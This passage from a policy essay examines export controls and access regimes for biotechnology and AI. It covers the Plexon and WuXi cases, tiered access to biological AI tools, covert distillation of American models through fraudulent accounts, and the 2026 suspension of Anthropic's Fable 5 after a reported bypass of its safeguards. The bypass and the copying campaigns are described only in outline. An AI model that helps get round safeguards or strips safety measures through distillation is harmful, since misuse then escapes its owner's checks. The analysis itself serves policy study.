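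The listing covered brain recorders without requiring BIS to define them. It also covered the Academy's computers, chemicals and spare parts, whether or not they were related to weapons. In a statement on the listings, reproduced in AJOT's *Commerce acts to deter misuse of biotechnology, other US technologies*, the Commerce Department acknowledged that biotechnology and medical innovation "can save lives" but accused China of using them to control its people and repress ethnic and religious minorities. BIS needed only to believe that the Academy would misuse some items to impose a presumption of refusal on all of them.

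The Academy still got American equipment after the listing. Between 10 February 2022 and 30 August 2023, Plexon, a small neuroscience company in Dallas, exported eight neural recording systems to it without a licence, according to MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026) and Export Law Blog's *Company Fined $1.7M for Export of Animal Mind-Reading Machine*. The first shipment was less than two months after the listing took effect. The systems record the electrical spikes of individual neurons through electrodes in animals' brains and sort the spikes.

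BIS announced a settlement on 14 August 2026. Plexon admitted the violations and agreed to a $1.7 million penalty and a five-year denial of export privileges, but BIS suspended both. It will waive them after five years if Plexon completes and pays for an external audit of its compliance programme and commits no further export violations.

The suspended penalty is large for the amount of trade involved. In September 2021 the US National Institute on Drug Abuse paid Plexon $64,925 for a neural recording system, according to a contract notice in SAM Daily (2021). Eight systems at that price would cost about $520,000, less than a third of the penalty, though prices vary with the equipment. The purchase also shows how ordinary the product is, since an American institute that studies addiction bought from the same range as a Chinese military academy.

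The Academy ordered through Plexon's distributor in Asia. Plexon built the systems in Dallas and shipped them through the distributor, and Export Law Blog found no indication that the distributor had revealed the final customer. The blog infers from BIS's wording that Plexon may not have known, and suggests that this explains the suspended penalty. BIS's documents also mention "an existing sales relationship", but according to the blog, they don't make clear whether Plexon was a party to it. Whether Plexon knew makes no legal difference, because a company can violate the EAR in this way without intending to.

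A list of names works only if someone checks the final customer's name, which the manufacturer may never see when it sells through a distributor. The same problem arises outside brain research. In April 2026 BIS announced a settlement with a Californian company that had sold about $400,000 worth of polyvinyl alcohol brushes through distributors to two listed Chinese companies, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). That penalty was also $1.7 million, and also suspended.

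Recipients can hide behind another name, too. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, admitted in 2025 that it had sold to a listed Chinese military university that used the alias "Central South CAD Center". BIS can respond by listing intermediaries. *Chinese Tech Equipment Distributor Listed by U.S. for Exports to Sanctioned Entity* (Rubenfeld and Xu, 2021) reported that in July 2021 BIS listed a Chinese company that distributed Western laboratory equipment and was majority-owned by a sanctioned organisation. But BIS has to discover an intermediary before it can list it, and a new company can then take its place.

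### A recorder that sends nothing back

In its charging documents against Plexon, BIS called the company's recorder a "brain-machine interface" and cited the 2018 notice on emerging technologies, as if it had already decided to restrict such devices. Export Law Blog objects that BIS had made no such decision and that the recorder does not meet BIS's own 2021 definition, which requires information to flow both ways. Plexon's system takes signals from the animal's brain and sends nothing back.

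The criticism is right about the wording, but it may be better evidence that the definition is poor than that BIS was wrong to worry about the recorder. Read strictly, a two-way definition would also exclude an implant that reads a paralysed patient's brain signals and moves a robotic hand, if the hand returns no sensation to the brain. Most people would call that implant a brain-computer interface. Recording and sorting signals is also the first stage of the process that BIS described, and Plexon lists brain-machine interfaces among the fields its equipment serves.

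The dispute did not affect the outcome, because the Academy was on the Entity List and needed a licence for the recorder however it was classified. BIS classified the system as a kind of computer equipment under 4A994.k, one of a series of codes with light requirements. A civilian university in China could probably have bought the same system without a licence, and if its scientists had then shared their recordings, the Academy could have had the data without the machine. A working product rule might have covered that sale, but it would also have covered sales to Chinese laboratories that study epilepsy or addiction.

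### When the evidence for a name is wrong

A government that names recipients must also identify them correctly. The case of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops, tests and manufactures medicines for other drug companies, shows what can happen when the evidence is poor. On 8 June 2026 the US Defense Department added it to the 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defence law, which identifies "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Unlike the Entity List, this list mainly restricts what the US government buys from a company, but both require officials to decide from incomplete evidence whether a medical organisation serves a rival's military.

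The department justified the listing in one sentence, which claimed that WuXi was indirectly owned by a Chinese state body and indirectly affiliated with the defence-industry regulator and the army. WuXi sued three days later. On 7 August Judge James Boasberg granted a preliminary injunction, which stops the department from enforcing the listing while the case continues. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes three mistakes that he found:

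- The department believed that a fund belonging to a state aerospace company owned 5.32 per cent of WuXi. In fact WuXi shares made up 5.32 per cent of the fund's own portfolio. The fund held about $200,000 of them, roughly 0.001 per cent of the company.
- The department inferred a link to the defence-industry regulator from government approvals for drug studies in which WuXi appeared. The approvals listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory, separately from the applicants and the institutions running the research.
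- The evidence of a link to the army was one study at the army's General Hospital. A WuXi subsidiary had served as an outside laboratory, and the applicant was a European drug company.

The judge found that the department's reasons did not support its conclusion, not that WuXi has no military ties, and he left the department free to list the company again with better reasons. The department removed WuXi in November "without prejudice to relisting", as Global Times' *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* reported. It has relisted a company before. In October 2024 it removed the lidar maker Hesai and relisted it at once on new evidence, and Hesai lost its court challenge, according to The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). The government has continued to defend the WuXi case.

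In China, experts quoted by the state-run Global Times took the removal as proof that Washington stretches national security beyond the facts. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization called the listing a pretext for suppressing Chinese biotechnology. The court's findings support the first claim in WuXi's case, since none of the three reasons for the listing held up when checked. They do not establish that the motive was suppression, because confusing a fund's portfolio with its ownership of a company looks at least as much like carelessness.

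WuXi's success would be hard to repeat against BIS. The company won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions, but the law behind the EAR largely exempts BIS's decisions from that Act. An organisation that BIS lists on similarly weak evidence would have fewer ways to expose the mistake.

A listing can do damage even if a court blocks it. WuXi's customers ended, paused or moved projects within weeks. The company as a whole did well and raised its 2026 forecast, but the customers who left still had to transfer their work, which can delay a drug's clinical trial or make the trial data less consistent.

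### The BIOSECURE Act list

WuXi may soon be on another list. The BIOSECURE Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, will bar US agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern". Agencies also won't be able to contract with a company that uses such equipment or services in federal work, or pay for them through grants and loans. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must publish the first list by 18 December 2026 but had not done so by late November.

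A company can get onto the list in two main ways, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update*. A company on the 1260H list qualifies if OMB finds that it is involved in biotechnology. OMB can also list a biotechnology company that it finds to be a risk to national security and either controlled by a foreign adversary or acting for that adversary's government. The injunction prevents WuXi from being listed the first way for now, but OMB was not a party to the lawsuit and can still use the second. A listed company can ask to be removed, and OMB has 90 days to respond.

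If agencies take all the time the Act permits, the prohibitions will begin around August or September 2028, and most existing contracts can run for five more years. Contracts with companies that were already on the 1260H list in December 2025, such as the gene-sequencing companies BGI and MGI, do not get this extension. The Act also makes exceptions for health care overseas and public health emergencies.

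The delay is there because American medicine depends heavily on Chinese suppliers. In a 2024 survey of 124 drug companies by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, 79 per cent had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturer, and 52 per cent said that moving production of a marketed medicine could take two to eight years. Smith and Tong report in *Pentagon names WuXi AppTec on Chinese military firms list, raising concerns* that WuXi was making much of the active ingredient for the obesity drug Zepbound in 2024. These estimates come largely from companies that would have to pay for the move, but a new factory does need regulatory approval before it can supply patients.

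### Hospitals, and the two methods together

The Business Council proposed easing the instrument rule with a licence exception for exports to hospitals and to organisations involved in medical research or drug development. The rule would then consider the recipient as well as the product, which would help the hospital that wants a research cytometer. However, the proposed exception is too wide, because its wording covers the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which does medical research, and the army's General Hospital. The Entity List would still block exports to the Academy, because BIS allows no licence exceptions for it, but other military hospitals and their civilian research partners might qualify.

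A narrower exception could name the hospitals that BIS has checked, require them to report how they use the instrument, and end if they transfer it. BIS would have to investigate each hospital, and the WuXi case shows that an agency can do this badly if it misreads the documents it relies on. The work is probably worthwhile for an expensive cytometer that stays in one room, but less so for cheap equipment that many laboratories buy.

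The table compares the two methods using evidence from these cases. Nobody involved counted the patients affected, so the last row describes how each method can harm patients without estimating how many.

| | Describing the product | Naming the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **What it catches** | Sales of the described item to any buyer in a restricted country, including military laboratories that the government has not identified. 3A069 covers cytometers with 26 or more detectors. | Sales of almost anything to the named organisation, including items that no one has managed to define. The Academy's listing covered Plexon's recorders without a brain-interface rule. |
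| **What it misses** | Items just below the threshold, equivalents made elsewhere (the Chinese cytometers with 38 and 64 channels) and data that others collect and share. | Orders through distributors or under other names, military users not yet on the list, and civilian partners who share results. Mistaken evidence can also undo a listing, as with WuXi. |
| **What it costs patients** | Hospitals and medical researchers lose access along with the military unless an exemption fits them. The FDA exemption covers authorised devices but not research models. A brain-interface rule could also delay clinical trials. | Hospitals that are not listed can still buy. Patients who depend on a listed organisation's research or medicines may wait longer, and projects can suffer even if a court later blocks the listing. |

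## Choosing what kind of access to grant

After judging the danger and checking the customer, an officer can still change what the customer receives. A hospital that wants a research cytometer might instead send its samples abroad for analysis, and a laboratory that asks for a model may need only its outputs. The table lists six forms of access, roughly from least to most revealing.

| Form of access | What the recipient learns | Can the owner withdraw it? | What the owner can observe | How it can leak |
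|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finished medicine or device** | How to use it, and whatever laboratory analysis of a sample shows | The owner can stop new supplies but cannot recall old ones | Orders and deliveries, but little of the use | Resale and reverse engineering |
| **Results of a query the owner runs** | Answers to questions the owner has agreed to | The owner can refuse new questions, but the recipient keeps old answers | Every question and answer, but not what happens to the answers | The recipient passes the answers on |
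| **Supervised API access** | Answers to its own questions, and how the model responds to many inputs | Yes, at once, apart from answers already given | Every query, but not always who is behind an account | Shared accounts, and distillation from large numbers of answers |
| **Weights on guarded machines** | How the model behaves in detail, including after retraining if the owner allows that | Yes, while the owner or a trusted host controls the machines | The jobs that users run and the files that leave | Theft of the weights, insiders, and outputs that reveal too much |
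| **Weights handed over** | Everything the model can do, and how to alter it | No. The contract can end, but the copy still works | Only what the recipient reports | Copying and onward sharing, possibly without the safeguards |
| **Open publication** | The same, for everyone | No | Download counts at most | Nothing is left to leak |

Owners lose the most control when they hand over the weights. Carter and Butchello (2026) note in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that if the developer publishes everything, some version will probably always be available. Researchers can get most of the same scientific value by working with the weights on guarded machines that prevent downloading. How well these machines protect the weights depends on inspections and technical locks.

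The order in the table is approximate. An API with no limit on queries can reveal more than an afternoon of access to a guarded machine. A medical device that runs an AI model on its own chip also contains the weights, so a buyer who can extract them gets them with the device. If an owner withholds the weights but publishes the code and training data, a rival with enough computing power can train an equivalent model itself.

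Companies already combine these forms of access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, online, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and has openly released a smaller version for academic research. Carter and Butchello point out that a hosted tool can reach more people than a published one, since many biologists lack the computers or programming skills to run a model themselves. A rival's hospitals might therefore get more use from an API than from the weights, although the weights would be more useful to their government.

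### Managed access for biological tools

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security. The framework sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk and sets requirements for users at each level. Users who want the full model (its code, data and weights) must meet stricter requirements than those who will use it through an API.

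| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, very low** | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| **2, low** | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| **3, medium** | Redesigns a virus commonly used in gene therapy so that patients' existing immunity does not block it | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
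| **4, high** | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experimental data | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Offering a tool through an API lowers the requirement by one level. A scientist who wants to query a level 4 tool faces the same checks as one who wants to download a level 3 tool.

A developer assigns the level by asking how far someone could misuse the tool, for example to make a pathogen more harmful. The level can rise if the tool was trained on new experimental data that others do not have, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or can work across many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello admit that no established method exists for this assessment. A good assessment requires knowledge of how weapons programmes work, which few academic developers have.

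Identity checks become stricter as the requirements rise. To confirm that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the provider checks an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution. If the user must also have a reason for access, the provider makes a call or inspects a government identity document, and looks for publications, conference talks or other signs that the person works in science. If the user must have a specific project, the provider checks grant papers and the institution's support, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that make DNA to order are often stricter when an order resembles part of a pathogen, and may require a signature from the customer's biosafety officer.

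An API provider can keep checking users after granting them access. It can flag an unusual number or pattern of queries, ask heavy users for more proof of identity, and screen requests that involve dangerous pathogens. Carter and Butchello consider many of these methods underdeveloped. They based their framework on interviews and a workshop with developers, funders and biosecurity experts, so it reflects informed opinion about what should work. Nobody has yet measured how much misuse it would prevent.

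### When the applicant's government is the concern

These checks are meant to stop a malicious person who poses as a scientist. A government that wants the tool can send a real virologist with a university affiliation and a grant, who would pass every check without lying. The government may have issued the identity document and paid for the grant, and the colleague who confirms the project may work for the same ministry.

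The checks may even favour such applicants. Several experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over new or poor ones. In a rival state, those institutions may also be the ones that work most closely with the government. Approving a scientist with good intentions doesn't solve the problem, because the government can later order her to hand over what she has or assign her to other work.

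A licensing officer is safer assuming that the rival government can obtain whatever its scientists obtain, and asking what it could do with that. The government can get the whole model if a scientist receives the weights, but only the answers she receives if she uses an API, and the owner has a record of those answers. When the concern is a state, the form of access therefore matters more than vetting the scientists. But the assumption is unfair to researchers whose government has no interest in their work, and they would lose access to weights they might need to check or improve a published result.

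Vetting still keeps out impostors and criminals, gives the provider someone to contact when a query looks wrong, and establishes where a customer works, which the provider must know to screen the customer against the Entity List.

The applicant may distrust the provider too. Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected some foreign scientists to find it difficult to use a platform run by an American government laboratory. One said scientists might withhold their identities for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. A scientist in a rival state has a further reason for caution, because a foreign organisation can learn from her registration and queries what her institute is working on.

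### Restricting training data instead of models

An owner can also restrict the data from which others could train a similar model. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for this. The levels classify data by what an AI model could learn from them:

- **BDL-0** covers everything not named in the other levels, which is the vast majority of biological data. Access is unrestricted.
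- **BDL-1** covers data that reveal general patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Users would get managed access.
- **BDL-2** covers traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect and whether they could cross to humans. Users would need an accredited identity.
- **BDL-3** covers how easily viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, how severe the illness is, and how well they resist immunity and medicines. An overseer would have to approve each use.
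- **BDL-4** covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more transmissible, more severe or better at evading immunity than known natural strains. Users would have to pass screening in advance.

For the top two levels, the proposal relies on trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved users bring their code to the data. Outputs may leave only after passing a check, and the operator would block the export of weights from models trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records. Nobody has shown that these systems can handle very large AI training runs.

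Bloomfield and colleagues give several reasons for starting with data. Computing power and coding skill are now widely available, but new measurements of pathogens require laboratories, expertise and money. The data also seem to affect what a model can do. ESM3 and Evo 2, a model of genomes, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. When some of the paper's researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, its predictions about them improved. If the data needed for such retraining were secure, a developer could publish a model with less worry about what others would add to it.

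Data restrictions may also last longer than a refusal to license a tool, because coding agents that can rebuild the tool can't recreate unpublished laboratory results. BIS's cytometer rule also addressed data, but by restricting the instrument that produces it. The BDL proposal would restrict the measurements instead, so a hospital could still buy the instrument.

The proposal is limited to newly created data, and it assumes that models need experimental data on what each genetic change does. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from its sequence alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from sequences. A more basic problem is that a rival state has its own laboratories and can make its own measurements. The restrictions would probably slow a small group much more than a national programme, and Bloomfield and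 colleagues accept that they will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a strong "teacher" model. Companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, notes that distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. The dispute is about distilling a model covertly or against its owner's terms. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to train competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict doing so without permission.

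American developers made their main accusations in February 2026. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a House committee in writing that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil models from OpenAI and other American laboratories, according to Defense One (2026). Lawfare reported that Google had described an attack on its Gemini models involving 100,000 queries.

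If Anthropic's numbers are right, the average account had fewer than 700 exchanges. An honest user could easily have as many, so a provider that only looks for unusually heavy users could miss copying on this scale. To catch it, the provider would also have to work out which accounts are connected.

The White House took up the accusation in April, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He referred to "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China, but named no companies. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, he accepted that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities and warned that the copiers can strip out safety measures. For a licensing officer, the loss of safety measures may be the more serious problem, since a weaker model without safeguards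 can be more useful to someone who means harm than a stronger one that refuses.

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot by name of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which it had released the week before. He cited information held by the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, the agencies said that the companies had extracted billions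 of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

China's embassy called the April claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In July the Chinese commerce ministry said the American accusations had no factual or legal basis. It also accused Washington of double standards, saying "it is understood" that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. After the September advisory the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, objected that the advisory contained no evidence.

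Chinese officials may be more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials told Chinese regulators that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to theft. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation and made no concrete commitments, but was open to acting against theft. Another Reuters source said Chinese developers have since asked their industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

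### What the public evidence supports

Public evidence of covert copying campaigns comes largely from the developers' own accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) supports sanctions against the Chinese laboratories but concedes that, as of spring 2026, the debate had relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. Those companies are well placed to detect copying because they can see their own logs, but they compete with the accused, and outsiders cannot check the logs. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April would require the government to investigate the accusations, report to Congress and publish a list of the companies responsible. That could make the evidence easier to judge.

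Moonshot's Kimi K3 introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of answers, according to an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation, which The Insider reported in its Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that Claude's text was in the training data, but it doesn't show how the text got there. Claude's answers also circulate on the public web, so Moonshot could have collected some without querying Claude. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the American claim of IP theft and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

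The best public evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models comes from their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using OpenAI's models in a similar way. This shows that the practice is real and fairly open, but not that the researchers used fraudulent accounts or that the government directed them. Chinese policy encourages distillation for industry, but the government documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

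Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory's work. The safest reading for choosing what access to grant is that an API can leak useful abilities in bulk, while a small number of answers leaks much less.

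### An outbreak in a rival state

Suppose a new virus is spreading in a rival state. Each month 100,000 people need treatment, and the outbreak will last six months. A company abroad owns an AI tool that designs antibody treatments, and its government is willing to license the company to supply one of three things: finished doses, designs on request or the model itself. The numbers in this example are invented.

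If the company sends only doses, it can supply 30,000 a month from the start. That treats 180,000 of the 600,000 patients, or 30 per cent.

If the company provides designs, the rival sends the genetic sequence of the virus, the company runs the tool, and the rival's own factories make the treatment. The factories need two months for testing and setting up production, after which they can treat everyone from then on, a total of 400,000 patients. The company can also send doses during the first two months, which brings the total to 460,000, or 77 per cent of all patients.

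If the company hands over the model, the rival's scientists need an extra half-month to install and learn it. The company can supply 75,000 doses while they prepare, and the factories can then make enough to treat another 350,000 patients, a total of 425,000, or 71 per cent.

Handing over the model becomes more attractive if the virus changes, because the rival can redesign the treatment without asking the company. Suppose each request to the company takes a week, during which 25,000 patients go untreated. Testing and production take equally long either way, so the comparison leaves them out. After one change, providing designs on request still treats more patients than handing over the model, 435,000 against 425,000. After two changes it treats fewer, at 410,000. If the company replies within a day, however, each change leaves only about 3,300 patients untreated, and the total after two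 changes is about 453,000. The company would therefore help more patients by having a team run queries day and night than by handing over the model.

The offers differ far more in what they reveal. Doses would let the rival analyse one medicine. Designs on request might give it 50 antibody sequences, all for the same virus. The researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers to improve a model that was already capable. A chatbot and a design tool are hard to compare, but 50 designs would probably do little to help a copy of the tool design antibodies for other viruses. Handing over the model would permanently give the rival everything the tool can do, for any virus and any purpose. Supplying doses first and then designs on request would therefore provide most of the health benefit while revealing little. If the rival had no suitable factories, neither the designs nor the model would help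 much, and the company would do best to make more doses.

Individual vetting could lead to a different answer. If the tool is at level 4, Carter and Butchello's framework lets identifiable, legitimate users have the full model for a specific project that requires it. The rival's public-health scientists are legitimate and have an urgent project, and they could argue that it requires the full model because the virus may change. But checking their identities and grants would not reveal what their government might do with the model after the outbreak.

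Laboratory data on the virus need separate treatment. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant, continuing outbreak, because fast sharing can save lives. The company could then send its measurements of the virus along with the designs. It could not take the measurements back when the outbreak ended, so this exception is safest if limited to data that doctors need immediately.

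The rival may still refuse, because to get designs it must send the virus's sequence, perhaps before it has told its own public about the outbreak, and its competitor learns from each new request how the epidemic is developing. It may also reasonably worry that the designs will stop coming during a diplomatic quarrel, since the United States used export controls in 2026 to temporarily cut foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, as Chen and Li note. The Shanghai team raised a related concern about distillation, warning that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

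If the rival refuses and needs three months to build its own tool and two more for testing and production, it treats 100,000 patients in this outbreak, compared with 460,000 if it accepts. It might still refuse so that it has its own tool for the next outbreak. The company can make dependence less of a problem by delivering several backup designs at the start, which the rival keeps whatever happens later. It could also place the tool with a host that neither government runs. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccine development, has committed to a broad-access platform for its own biological AI tools, but it is unknown whether two rival governments would both trust such a host.

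## Licensing access to an AI model: the Anthropic case of June 2026

The United States has twice tried to license advanced AI models as exports. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule on model weights but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to restrict two Anthropic models, including network access to them, and it withdrew the restriction after 18 days.

### The rule on weights

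The AI Diffusion Rule created a new code, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of closed models. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with a trillion weights reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

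BIS would have required a licence to send such weights to many countries, with a presumption of refusal for China. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the main exception covered companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries, provided they stored the weights securely and outside arms-embargoed countries. An American company could therefore have installed a model in its own data centres across much of the world, but would have needed a licence to give the weights to a local company in a country outside the allied group.

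The rule also accounted for foreign availability. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if its training had passed the threshold. As open-weight models improved, BIS would have had to release older closed models from the requirement. If the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks, a closed model might have stayed under the rule for only about that long.

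Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS abandoned the rule two days earlier. It planned to formally rescind it by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier. Even in force, the rule would have covered only people who received the weights, so someone in Beijing who typed questions into a model running in Virginia would not have needed a licence.

### From release to reversal

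Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Both are distinct from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shared with a limited group in April and AISI tested in the spring. Some legal commentary confuses Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026), for example, dates the release of Mythos 5 to April.

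At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). As with deemed exports, permanent residents did not count as foreign, but the requirement still applied to some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night.

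Talks began at once. By 15 June, company engineers were meeting officials at the Commerce Department, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions about his authority, his evidence and what it would take to lift the restriction.

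On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first, probably because the government could name and check its users.

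Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It had also trained a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also wrongly blocks more ordinary programming requests.

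### Why nationality screening failed

Whether Anthropic needed a licence for a user depended on the user's nationality, but the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A network address gives a rough location at best. If a French engineer in Texas and her American colleague both use the model at work, their requests look alike. Even asking for her passport would not establish whether a licence was needed, because she counts as a foreign person if she has a temporary work visa but not if she is a permanent resident.

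Users on business accounts were even harder to sort by nationality. One company account may serve thousands of employees, and some requests do not come directly from a person. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, points to API calls, internal tools with the model built in, autonomous agents and systems that forward data to the model automatically. Anthropic cannot check the nationality of people who use another company's software, so each customer would have had to check its own staff and users.

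This should have been easier for Mythos 5, because only about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), and a firm can look up its employees' immigration status. Yet Lutnick exempted the approved organisations' foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American, so they needed an exemption mainly because of their foreign staff. Apparently, dividing a security team by citizenship was more trouble than it was worth, even for firms the government trusted.

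The type of licence did not suit a mass-market service either. Lutnick asked for "individually-validated" licences, which BIS normally grants for particular transactions, such as the sale of a synthesiser to one university. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and BIS can take 90 days to process one application. Lutnick restored access by exempting users and then withdrawing the requirement.

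As a result, a restriction on foreigners also cut off Americans, including people using the models to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. That might let it restrict access more precisely next time. But a nationality check would more reliably stop a Canadian developer who answers truthfully than it would stop a foreign intelligence service, which can recruit an American citizen or set up an American company.

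### Competing accounts of the motive

The public accounts broadly agree that the government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The accounts disagree about how serious the finding was and how Anthropic responded.

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. An administration official gave a somewhat different reason in Axios' *Scoop*, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened the defences of its own national security apparatus, which might take a few weeks. This argument for delay also applies to American users, since an American attacker can do the same damage.

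The official also said that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds when they saw Amazon's report.

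Anthropic called the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the letter, complained that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model from Moonshot, could identify the weaknesses described in the report. If so, the bypass gave an attacker no added capability, and a user in China could have got the same help from a domestic model.

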